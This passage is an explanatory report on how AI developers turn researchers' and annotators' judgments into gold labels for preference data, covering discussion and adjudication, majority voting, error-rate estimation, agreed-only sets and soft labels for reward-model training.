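| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Hearing about it |
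| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer text |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answers the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

Discussion should work well for misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which make up 26% of the disagreements, because one person can settle them in a minute or two by showing the other a sentence or a paper. Professional work has many disagreements of this kind. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) note in *Thomson*, a report on models for legal, tax and journalistic work, that a very old precedent may still be binding while later rulings have superseded others. If two lawyers disagree because one missed the later ruling, the other can point it out. Chen and colleagues also try to match their automated tests to human judgments as closely as possible, so an expert's uncorrected mistake could carry over into the tests.

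Confusing text and unclear instructions account for another 11%. Discussion can reveal these problems, but the developer should fix the item or the instructions so that the next pair doesn't have the same argument. The written guidance told researchers to judge the proposals themselves rather than how well they answered the prompt, yet people still disagreed about it.

The remaining identified causes, different expectations and different priorities, make up 44%. Researchers can exchange reasons for expecting a technique to work, and one may have better reasons than the other, but sometimes nobody will know whether it works until someone tries it. Baig and colleagues suggest assigning researchers to narrower areas where they are experts. That could reduce disagreements caused by ignorance, although experts in the same area also have different expectations.

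In one recorded disagreement, a researcher favored a proposal because it was a simple first step that others could build on, while her partner marked it down as unoriginal. After talking, they understood each other's reasons and agreed to disagree. She gave the two leading proposals the same score but still ranked her favorite first, and he kept his own first choice. More discussion would probably not have helped, because neither had missed anything. To produce a single label, someone would have to decide how much originality matters for this purpose, and a senior researcher could do that better than the pair could by talking longer.

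### From discussed scores to gold labels

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only post-discussion preferences with strong confidence and a score gap of at least two points. Few pairs of proposals for the same prompt met these conditions, so they also paired proposals that the same researcher had scored for different prompts. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

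Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from held-out researchers, who were not part of the discussion, because often none of them had scored both proposals in a pair. The higher-scoring proposal matched the gold label 77% of the time across the 85 pairs without ties. Agreement was 83% using only held-out researchers who had scored both proposals, but this covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

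The estimate depends on which pairs are in the benchmark. When Baig and colleagues applied the ten-appearance limit by removing pairs at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs that contain none of the four most repeated proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 gold labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with that person's taste. On 16 pairs, most of the held-out judgments contradicted the gold label.

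Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low, because researchers use the 1-to-5 scale differently and comparing scores from different people adds noise. But there are also two reasons to think it is too high. They checked their filters on the same judgments they used for the estimate. They also collected judgments from four of the researchers on 24 more prompts, using a slightly different method of writing proposals, and left these out of the benchmark after finding much lower agreement.

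The filters also changed which comparisons were in the set. A wide gap between scores usually means that one proposal is clearly better, and people agree more on clear comparisons, with or without discussion. Part of the rise from 53% to 77% therefore comes from removing hard comparisons rather than settling them. Removing them is reasonable for a benchmark, but it leaves a developer without labels for the close comparisons that caused the disagreement.

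### What a model's score against these labels can show

Baig and colleagues tested language models that matched between 41% and 60% of the gold labels, with Fable 5 highest. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so nearly all are consistent with guessing. The paper treats 77% as human performance, but higher scores are possible. The right-answer model implies that a perfect judge would match between 87% and 100% of the gold labels, if those labels are at least as accurate as the held-out judgments and errors are independent.

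Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest. Random errors in gold labels can pull a good judge's score down toward 50%, but they can't push the expected score below it. A score below 50% must come from luck, which is quite possible with 92 pairs, or from a consistent difference between the model's preferences and the researchers'.

Baig and colleagues found one such difference. On the 18 pairs of proposals for the same prompt, five models scored 17 points higher on average when the prompt was hidden. The models had apparently been rewarding proposals for answering the prompt well, which was against the guidance. The request also affected scores, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's judgment and 62% when asked for its own. A low score against these labels therefore shows that a model disagrees with a few researchers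 under particular instructions. It is evidence of worse judgment only to the extent that the researchers were right.

### Adjudicated labels in medical imaging

Medical researchers have used adjudication for longer, and on questions that more often have a right answer. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) used it to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Retinal specialists separately graded photographs of the retina, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, which became the reference standard.

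The researchers compared this standard with the majority decision of a group of ophthalmologists, eye doctors who are not necessarily retina specialists. The majority caught 83.8% of the cases that the specialists had graded as moderate or worse, and correctly cleared 98.1% of the others. The two standards gave different grades in 193 cases, most often (36%) because the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Discussion should fix this kind of mistake, because if only one doctor in three sees a bulge, that doctor can point it out to the others instead of being outvoted.

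The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the specialists also had more relevant training than the ophthalmologists. And since the adjudicated grade was the standard, any disagreement with it counted as the ophthalmologists' mistake.

A follow-up study, *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), came closer to a test by outsiders. Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues had five panels of three retina specialists adjudicate the same 499 images. One panel met in person, and the other four used an online tool in which the specialists took turns reviewing disputed images. The online panels' final grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's, with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. No panel had heard another's discussion, so adjudication gave reproducible results on this task. The study doesn't show how much of that reliability came from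 discussion, since majority votes by separate panels might also have agreed well.

Krause and colleagues also found that a developer may not need to adjudicate every image. They tuned their grading algorithm on a small set of adjudicated images and gave it higher-resolution pictures. The chance that it would rank a random image with moderate or worse disease above a random image without it rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. Some of this gain came from the better pictures, but adjudicating only a small tuning set is sensible because adjudication takes so much of the experts' time.

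These results probably carry over to comparisons in which one response contains an error that someone can point out, since whether an image shows a microaneurysm is also a question of fact. They are much weaker evidence about the choice between a short answer and a thorough one, which depends partly on taste.

### Does discussion produce conformity?

People may give way in a discussion because a colleague is senior or stubborn, even when no one has shown them a mistake. Their answers can also converge without any pressure. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions several times, and some of them saw other people's answers between rounds. Among those who did, estimates converged and confidence rose, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

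That last result is a concern for any method that selects labels by confidence after discussion. Two researchers who find that they agree may both report strong confidence, even if they share a mistake, so their confidence would partly reflect the agreement itself. Labels selected this way could still match held-out researchers more often, because two independent judges who agree are more likely to be right than one judge alone. But the improvement would come from the agreement, not from anything said in the discussion.

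There is also good evidence that discussion can help. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the initial individual answers. Even the combined answers of just four groups were more accurate than the average of thousands of individuals' answers.

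People in the 2011 study saw only each other's numbers, while those in the 2018 study could explain how they had reached theirs. This difference may account for the results. Without a reason to evaluate, people can do little with someone else's number except move toward it or ignore it. The 2018 groups were also separate, so a mistake that persuaded one group did not spread to the rest. But both studies used questions with known numerical answers, so neither shows what happens when people discuss which of two good responses they prefer.

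The research proposal experiment is consistent with some conformity. If partners had moved toward each other at random, their agreement with the other pair would have stayed about the same, as it did over all preferences. But agreement rose sharply among confident preferences with wide score gaps, which suggests that partners were not only conforming. The two researchers who agreed to disagree also show that partners did not always give way. Recording the revised scores separately probably made it easier for them to keep disagreeing.

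Even helpful discussion makes the labels less independent. Four researchers who have discussed their labels in pairs no longer provide four separate opinions, and if each pair always ends in agreement, they provide only two. A developer who counts their revised labels as four votes will overestimate how certain the majority label is.

Researchers can limit conformity by keeping a record of their original labels, revising in private and letting junior colleagues speak before senior ones. A developer can also check who wins the arguments and whether the winners are right. When a discussion ends in one researcher's favor, held-out researchers can label the same comparison without knowing the outcome. If the right answer always wins, a held-out researcher who is right 84% of the time will agree with the winner 84% of the time. If seniority decides the outcome, or if the comparison was a toss-up,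 they will agree about half the time.

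## Building a gold set from several researchers' labels

A developer who has several researchers' labels for each comparison can combine them into one answer, for example by majority vote, or keep only the comparisons on which the researchers agree. Both results are sometimes called a consensus gold set. Combining labels reduces random mistakes while keeping the hard comparisons. Keeping only agreed comparisons gives cleaner labels, but largely by removing the hard ones, so annotators score higher on the set than they would on ordinary work.

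### Majority vote

Suppose each of three researchers picks the better response with probability a, and one researcher's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

If a is 84%, as the right-answer model implies for OpenAI's researchers, this comes to 93%. With five researchers, it would be 97%. In the earlier screening example, gold labels that were 93% accurate would widen the gap between the two annotators' expected scores from 6.8 points to 8.6.

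The gain from majority voting depends on researchers making independent mistakes. In the example of researchers drawn to vivid detail, one researcher is right about 70% of the time, and a majority of three is right 76% of the time. Adding more researchers can't raise this above 80%, because voting makes their shared mistake more likely. When the vivid response is worse, one researcher is right 16% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 7% of the time.

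Voting also doesn't make a label more stable when researchers are evenly divided. A new panel of three is as likely to reverse the label as a single new researcher is.

### OpenAI's test of majority voting

Stiennon and colleagues tried combining their hired annotators' labels by vote. On the training comparisons that enough annotators had judged, a single annotator's label matched the researchers' label 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three annotators matched it 77% of the time.

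The right-answer model predicts almost the same gain. Annotators also agreed with each other 72% of the time, so annotators and researchers would each be right about 83% of the time. A majority of three annotators would be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher on

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 78%

of comparisons. If all the disagreement had come from toss-ups, voting would have left the rate at 72%. The result therefore suggests that toss-ups were a minority. Both rates fit, for example, if a fifth of the comparisons were toss-ups and opinion on the rest was split 87 to 13.

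That share is very uncertain, because Stiennon and colleagues give no error bar for the 77%. If the true rate were 75%, the same calculation would put the share of toss-ups at 40%, and if it were 78%, at almost zero. Habits that the annotators shared with each other but not with the researchers would also reduce the gain and be easy to mistake for toss-ups.

If mistakes were independent, gold labels chosen by a vote of three annotators would have been 92% accurate, compared with 83% for one researcher's labels. OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. One label is reasonable for training data, but a developer uses each gold label to score many annotators, so a wrong gold label does more harm than a wrong training label.

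### Estimating each judge's accuracy

A majority vote gives a careful researcher and a careless one equal weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each judge's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They addressed this problem for medical records, in which several doctors may record different answers for the same patient.

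Suppose three researchers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each label the same 100 comparisons. Ana and Ben agree on 86 of them, Ana and Carla on 68, and Ben and Carla on 66, so the average agreement between pairs is 73%. The table sorts the comparisons by who disagreed.

| Labels | Comparisons | Chance the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60 | over 99% | over 99% |
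| Ana alone differs | 6 | 68% | 53% |
| Ben alone differs | 8 | 79% | 83% |
| Carla alone differs | 26 | 98% | 99% |

The method starts by treating the majority's choice as the right answer. Ana differs from it on 6 comparisons, Ben on 8 and Carla on 26, so their estimated accuracies are 94%, 92% and 74%.

It then uses these accuracies to estimate how likely each majority label is to be right. Ana's accuracy of 94% gives odds of about 15.7 to 1 that she is right, compared with 11.5 to 1 for Ben and 2.85 to 1 for Carla. When Ben and Carla agree and Ana differs, the odds that Ben and Carla are right are 11.5 × 2.85 / 15.7, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a 68% chance.

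The next step is to estimate the accuracies again, giving partial credit. Ana gets 32% credit for each of the six comparisons on which she disagreed with the others. The new accuracies are 93.8%, 91.2% and 70.7%. These change the chances in the table, which change the accuracies again. After a few dozen rounds, the accuracies settle at 95%, 90% and 70%. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure. Cai and Li use the same kind of alternation to estimate how attentive users are.

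In this example, the majority is right on 95.3% of comparisons, hardly more than Ana alone. The main benefit of having several labels is that disagreements show which comparisons to recheck. On the six where Ana was outvoted, her label and the majority's are almost equally likely to be right, so a fourth researcher's label would help most there.

This version gives each judge a single accuracy. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can also detect a judge who favors one answer. This requires labels with a consistent meaning, which "first response" lacks if the developer shuffles the order. "Longer response" would work, since a judge who favors length would make most of their mistakes when the shorter response is better.

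Because the method uses separate error rates for each annotator, it can overrule a majority. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1. The first two annotators mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1, while the third mislabels only 10% of category 1 items. Given all three annotators' error rates and how common each category is, the majority has only an 11% chance of being right.

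Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdworkers per item and at less than half the cost of the usual approach with trained annotators. It gave most items a high-confidence label, even for words that trained annotators had often disagreed on. Uebersax's *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (1989) also gives formulas that combine raters' opinions more accurately than majority or unanimity rules. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, reports that statistical models have proved better than majority voting at producing gold labels.

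### Two judges and no perfect reference

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Treating the older test as perfect makes the new one look worse than it is. Walter and Irwig, in a review of methods for this problem, warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right similarly biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan, applies the same model to human raters and diagnostic tests.

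In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two imperfect tests are enough to estimate their error rates if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population gives four possible combinations of results. Their shares add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers. The resulting six numbers match the six unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population.

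Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium. In the school district, the Tine test was negative for 4 of the 18 people who tested positive on the Mantoux test. If the Mantoux test were perfect, the Tine test would have missed 22% of cases. Hui and Walter estimate that the Tine test misses about 3% of cases, and that most of the apparent misses were false positives on the Mantoux test. In the sanatorium study, the Tine test also missed about 3% of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

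A developer could use the same method to separate an annotator's mistakes from a researcher's. Both people would compare responses to two sets of prompts. One set might be requests for detailed explanations, where the longer response is usually better, and the other might be quick factual questions, where the shorter one usually is. The developer would record whether each person picked the longer response, then calculate both people's error rates without treating either person as correct.

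The assumptions are hard to meet, however. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a veterinary paper, lists them: at least two populations, the same error rates in each, and tests whose mistakes are independent once the true condition is known. Error rates differ when a researcher finds long explanations harder to judge than factual answers, and mistakes are probably not independent when an annotator learned the task from that researcher's choices.

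### When these methods fail

Like the right-answer formula, both methods must assume that the judges do better than chance. That assumption is safe for most researchers, but two other problems are more serious.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every comparison has a right answer. If 46% of comparisons were clear to everyone and 54% were toss-ups, three researchers would split two to one on about 40% of comparisons, all of them toss-ups. The method would estimate that each researcher is right 84% of the time and that the majority is right on 84% of the split comparisons, even though the labels on those comparisons are random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative, GLAD, which estimates a difficulty for each item as well as an ability for each judge. That helps when some items are harder than others, but GLAD still assumes that a right answer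 exists.

Shared mistakes can be worse. In the example above, Carla differs from the other two on 26 comparisons, and the method assigns a 99% probability to her being wrong. But Ana and Ben may have written the instructions together and learned to prefer the same kind of response. If Carla were right every time, Ana would be right on 68 comparisons and Ben on 66, and the table would contain the same numbers. The method would then have rated the best judge lowest and assigned a 99% probability to 26 wrong labels. Collecting more comparisons from the same three people would make the estimates look more precise without correcting the error.

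More judges don't necessarily help either. If every judge makes the same mistake on 10% of comparisons, a thousand judges will still get 10% wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods that assume judges err independently can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong as the number of judges grows, even when every judge is better than chance. The paper also gives an example with three judges in which such a method assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong answer, even though it is given each judge's exact error rates.

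Balasubramanian and colleagues focus mainly on language models used as judges, which may share training data and prompts. In their tests of six such models on judgments of relevance, toxicity and summaries, a method that allowed for dependence between judges outperformed the standard ones. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites another recent method, CARE, that models judges' shared errors without gold labels. But such a method can separate a shared mistake from a right answer only by making some other assumption about how the judges behave.

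A fourth judge lets a team check for some of these problems. With three judges, the table's four rows contain just enough information to estimate the three accuracies, so they can't also test the model. Adding the fourth increases the table to eight rows but adds only one accuracy to estimate, which leaves enough information for a test. A poor fit suggests that the judges share mistakes or that some comparisons are toss-ups. The fourth judge should come from outside the team, because the model can still fit perfectly when all four judges share a mistake.

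### Keeping only the comparisons on which judges agree

According to Ziegler and colleagues, Scale AI used benchmark questions to check the freelancers who labeled data for the 2019 project. Scale taught the task to a small number of trusted annotators and collected many questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these with the freelancers' real work, kept a running estimate of each person's performance, and removed those who did badly. The benchmark questions all used text from the original model. Freelancers could not tell them apart from real work at first, but it became possible to do so as training changed the model's writing.

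Freelancers who passed these checks still agreed with OpenAI's researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with one another. These freelancers may have had different standards from the researchers, or the benchmark questions may have been too easy to show the difference.

Anthropic used a similar rule in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which tested reward models on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the less harmful response. The researchers required all four to agree so that the labels would be more reliable.

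*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model ignores a user's stored preferences when they don't suit the situation, such as a taste for jokes and emojis when it is writing to a court clerk. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each situation. They kept only the labels on which all three agreed, which were 94.3% of the candidates. This implies that any two of them agreed about 96% of the time on average.

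That is far above the 73% for OpenAI's researchers, but Yoon and colleagues had chosen questions with clear answers. They kept 39 of 49 situations and dropped those where judgments might depend on culture or personal relationships, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. Most of the 5.7% of candidates they later removed were also borderline. They acknowledge that the benchmark may not fully cover informal or socially delicate communication, where models might make the most mistakes about what is appropriate.

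Unanimity doesn't guarantee that a comparison is clear, because three judges who choose at random agree a quarter of the time. If 54% of comparisons are toss-ups and researchers always agree on the rest, toss-ups make up 23% of the comparisons on which three researchers agree and 13% of those on which four agree. The table shows how often a held-out researcher would match each kind of gold label if two researchers agree 73% of the time.

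| Gold label | Comparisons kept | Match if every comparison splits 84 to 16 | Match if 46% are clear and 54% toss-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Three agree | 60% | 83% | 89% |
| Four agree | 50 to 53% | 84% | 94% |

If mistakes are spread evenly, requiring a fourth researcher to agree has almost no benefit, because most of the remaining mismatches with a held-out researcher are that researcher's own mistakes. If disagreement comes from toss-ups, the fourth label removes about half of the remaining toss-ups. A held-out researcher doesn't match every label in either case, although the researchers who made the set agree on 100% of it. They agree on 100% because the set includes only items they agreed on, so that figure shouldn't be reported as their reliability.

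### What a set of agreed comparisons hides

Suppose an annotator matches the majority label on 95% of the comparisons where three researchers agree and on 50% of the rest. The three agree on about 60% of comparisons, so the annotator's score on ordinary work would be

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 50% = 77%

A gold set of agreed comparisons would show only the first annotator's 95%. Another annotator who scored 95% on agreed comparisons and 80% on the rest would get the same score on the gold set, although their overall score would be 89%.

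The difference matters more when training comparisons are hard. On the hardest comparisons in the 2020 project, where researchers agreed about 65% of the time, three researchers would be unanimous on just under half. The first annotator's overall score would fall to 71%, while their score on the gold set would stay at 95%. Close comparisons can make up much of the training data, as they did in the 2019 project.

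An annotator who scores 50% on the disputed comparisons may not be at fault. If those comparisons are all toss-ups, no annotator can expect to score higher. But if they have right answers and each researcher is right 84% of the time, a perfect annotator would match the majority on 84% of them, so a score of 50% is 34 points below the best possible. Researchers can't tell these two cases apart with a gold set that leaves out disputed comparisons.

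It also can't show how the annotator reached 50%. One person might choose at random whenever the answer isn't obvious, while another might always pick the longer response, which happens to match the majority half the time. The first adds noise to the training data, but the second teaches the reward model to favor length.

Filtering by confidence or by the gap between scores, as Baig and colleagues did for their research proposals, has a similar effect. A filtered set is still useful for comparing how people or models handle clear cases, as long as the developer reports what share of comparisons the filter removed.

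### Separate sets for checking and teaching

A developer can use comparisons the researchers agree on to catch careless work, and disputed ones to teach judgment. If a careful annotator scores 95% on the agreed comparisons, someone who guesses on a fifth of them would score 86%. A developer could tell the two apart with about 110 items, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. On ordinary comparisons, where a careful annotator matches the researcher only 73% of the time, this would take more than 1,000 items. The developer should keep replacing the items with new ones that use the current model's responses, so that annotators don't learn to recognize them, as Scale's freelancers eventually did.

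Having three researchers label each of 500 comparisons would supply both sets. At 73% agreement, about 300 would be unanimous and 200 disputed. The developer should keep the individual votes on the disputed comparisons, since those votes can later serve as soft labels.

To estimate the quality of an annotator's ordinary work, the developer needs a random sample of current training comparisons, including those on which the researchers disagree. For this sample, combining the researchers' labels is better than dropping the disputed comparisons, which would leave out the part of the job on which annotators differ most.

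## Keeping disagreement in the label

Discussion and voting both produce a single winner for each comparison. A developer can instead keep a soft label, which records the share of researchers who chose each response. If three of five researchers prefer response A, the label is 60% A. A reward model can then learn that the choice was close, and annotators lose little or nothing for taking either side of a toss-up. The disagreement can also show where the instructions are unclear, which helps the people who write them. But a handful of researchers' choices give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides, and some of those choices may not reflect a stable preference.

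### The argument for recording splits

The argument for keeping disagreement in the label begins with the claim that some comparisons would divide each new group of careful judges. Such a recurring split may mean that the two responses are equally good or that the criteria do not settle the choice. A gold label that names only the winner discards this evidence, because a 3–2 decision looks the same as a 5–0 decision.

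*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reproduces two comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization data, each with 22 judgments. The judgments split 11 to 11 on two summaries about someone choosing between childhood places and new ones for a road trip. On two summaries about a woman dating a married man, all 22 favored the same one. If each judgment had an 84% chance of favoring the more popular summary in every comparison, an 11–11 split would occur about once in 5,500 comparisons with 22 judgments each. The dataset has about 65,000 judgments, and most comparisons received only one, so it would probably contain no such split. Some comparisons must therefore be much closer than others, though two hand-picked examples don't show how many.

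Keeping disagreement in the label doesn't require assuming that close comparisons have no right answer, since people can also disagree about a fact that is hard to check. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) went much further and claimed that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative and most closely related to agreement. That is hard to accept, since judges who share a misconception can agree perfectly and be wrong. Their practical proposal, which doesn't depend on that claim, is to have many people annotate the same sentence and use the pattern of answers to show the range of reasonable interpretations.

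Majority voting can also make gold labels inconsistent, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran argued in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021). They describe two sentences with similar content, only one of which the majority labels as hate speech. The same can happen with comparisons. Suppose three of five researchers always prefer brief answers, two always prefer detailed ones, and a random panel of three votes on each comparison. The brief answer wins with seven of the ten possible panels, so three in ten gold labels favor the detailed answer even though no researcher changed their mind. An annotator who has correctly learned that most of the team prefers brief answers is marked wrong on those three.

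Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, used the term "human label variation" to cover disagreement, subjectivity and cases with several plausible answers, and argued that this variation affects how researchers collect data and how they train and evaluate models. This was a position paper, so it offers reasons more than measurements. The idea has since become common. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes a shift toward treating disagreement as a valuable signal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators by how they agree to model their different perspectives.

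In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets of judgments about arguments and found that only 24 included each annotator's own labels.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

The largest study of divided preferences between language model responses is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 comparisons) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). In MultiPref, four annotators judged each comparison and could call a response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. A comparison counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was strong. By this standard, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and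 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

Annotators' mistakes can also cause disagreement, so the 39% doesn't by itself show that people wanted different things. If every comparison had a right answer and each annotator independently found it 84% of the time, four annotators would not all agree on about half the comparisons. The researchers' attempt to identify the causes of disagreement is better evidence. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each. They could assign several causes to one comparison.

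| What the disagreement concerned | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How to read an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

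Disagreement over which response is better does not always look like carelessness. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. Another prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, and one response described such a server while the other began acting as one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes and unclear prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements, and that most are not annotation errors. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the responses, and two responses can differ in length without length being the reason people disagreed. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Baig and colleagues, who recorded their judges' discussions, traced about a quarter of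 disagreements to misreadings and gaps in knowledge.

Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. A developer can write a rule for refusals or unclear prompts, and can correct many errors by checking the labels again. But no rule will make everyone want the same length of answer about necklaces, so a label for that comparison is more accurate if it records the split in preferences.

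### When models disagree, experts often do too

Collecting several expert labels for every item takes a lot of time, so it would help to know in advance which items will divide people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that disagreement among language models is a useful guide. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models classify them under written rules. The three researchers classified the same texts independently. They measured disagreement among the models on a scale where 0.5 means an even division. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, it averaged 0.075 on texts the researchers classified unanimously and 0.250 on texts that split them.

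They then recruited five political scientists who specialized in the subjects of two of the studies. For each study, the specialists classified the ten texts on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which the models had agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other on 93% of judgments about the high-agreement texts and 60% about the low-agreement texts. With two possible labels, 60% is not far above guessing. Each group had only 20 texts, but the drop is roughly three standard errors.

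The three researchers' agreement fell by the same amount, but crowdworkers' agreement didn't fall. It was about 60% on the texts the models agreed on and 66% on the others. Careless labeling can apparently hide the difference between clear and difficult texts, so a developer should look for informative disagreement among careful judges.

The texts that are hard for both models and experts may be ambiguous, or both may tend to misread them. Either way, researchers can use the models to find items that need more labels. But these texts were classified under written rules, and when people choose between two good responses, they may disagree for reasons that don't affect models.

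### Soft labels and the reward gap

Suppose three of five researchers prefer response A. As before, a reward model that scores A higher than B by g predicts that a person will pick A with probability σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g). With a soft label of 60%, the penalty in training is

−0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this penalty is σ(g) − 0.6. The penalty is therefore lowest when the reward model predicts 60%, which happens at a gap of

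g = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If the developer records only that A won, the penalty is −ln σ(g). Its slope, σ(g) − 1, is always negative, so this comparison always pushes the gap g upward. The label sets no limit on the gap, but other comparisons and the end of training keep it finite.

Training on all five votes separately has the same effect as the soft label, because three penalties for A and two for B add up to five times the formula above. Even one vote per comparison works on average if the developer picks the judge at random, since about 60% of the votes on many similar comparisons will favor A. OpenAI's practice of collecting mostly one label per comparison therefore preserved disagreement across the dataset. A developer removes disagreement by taking a majority vote or by teaching every annotator to resolve close calls the same way.

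A soft label from five researchers is imprecise. If three of the five prefer A, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 23% to 88%, which corresponds to a log-odds gap between −1.2 and 2.0. It would take about 90 judges to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) similarly warns that there are often too few annotators to capture the full diversity of opinion.

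Five researchers will also all agree on one toss-up in 16 by chance. If they all choose A, the label is 100% A, which pushes the gap up without limit, as a hard label does. A simple correction is to add one imaginary vote to each side. A 5–0 result then becomes six votes out of seven, with a gap of 1.8, and a 3–2 result becomes four out of seven, with a gap of 0.29.

### Tests of training with disagreement

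Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn to recognize close calls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model once on majority labels and once on every annotator's label, then tested both versions on 500 new comparisons from each dataset. Training on every label made the reward model less confident overall. On MultiPref comparisons where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, its average predicted probability for the response it favored fell from 79% to 67%. Where most annotators saw a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%.

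But neither method enabled the model to predict which new comparisons would divide people. Models trained on every label scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2 at separating diverging comparisons from agreed ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Soft labels set the right target for comparisons in the training data, but a reward model may still be overconfident about a divisive comparison it hasn't seen.

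A single score also can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the judges love and half dislike. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict both the average score and how much people's scores would vary. These models scored 0.62 and 0.58 at recognizing diverging comparisons and were at least as accurate at predicting preferences. A version that predicted the probability of each helpfulness score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. This is an improvement, but it is still too unreliable to determine whether a particular comparison is divisive.

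Gooding and Mansoor had earlier tested which comparisons to train on. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's data: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set that matched the original range of agreement, and a random sample. The matched set produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set clearly produced the least accurate. Their method trained on a single winner for each comparison, and in the lowest-agreement set those winners were probably close to random, which would explain the poor result.

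The four reward models also learned different things. The researchers compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match exactly.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
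| Matched range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
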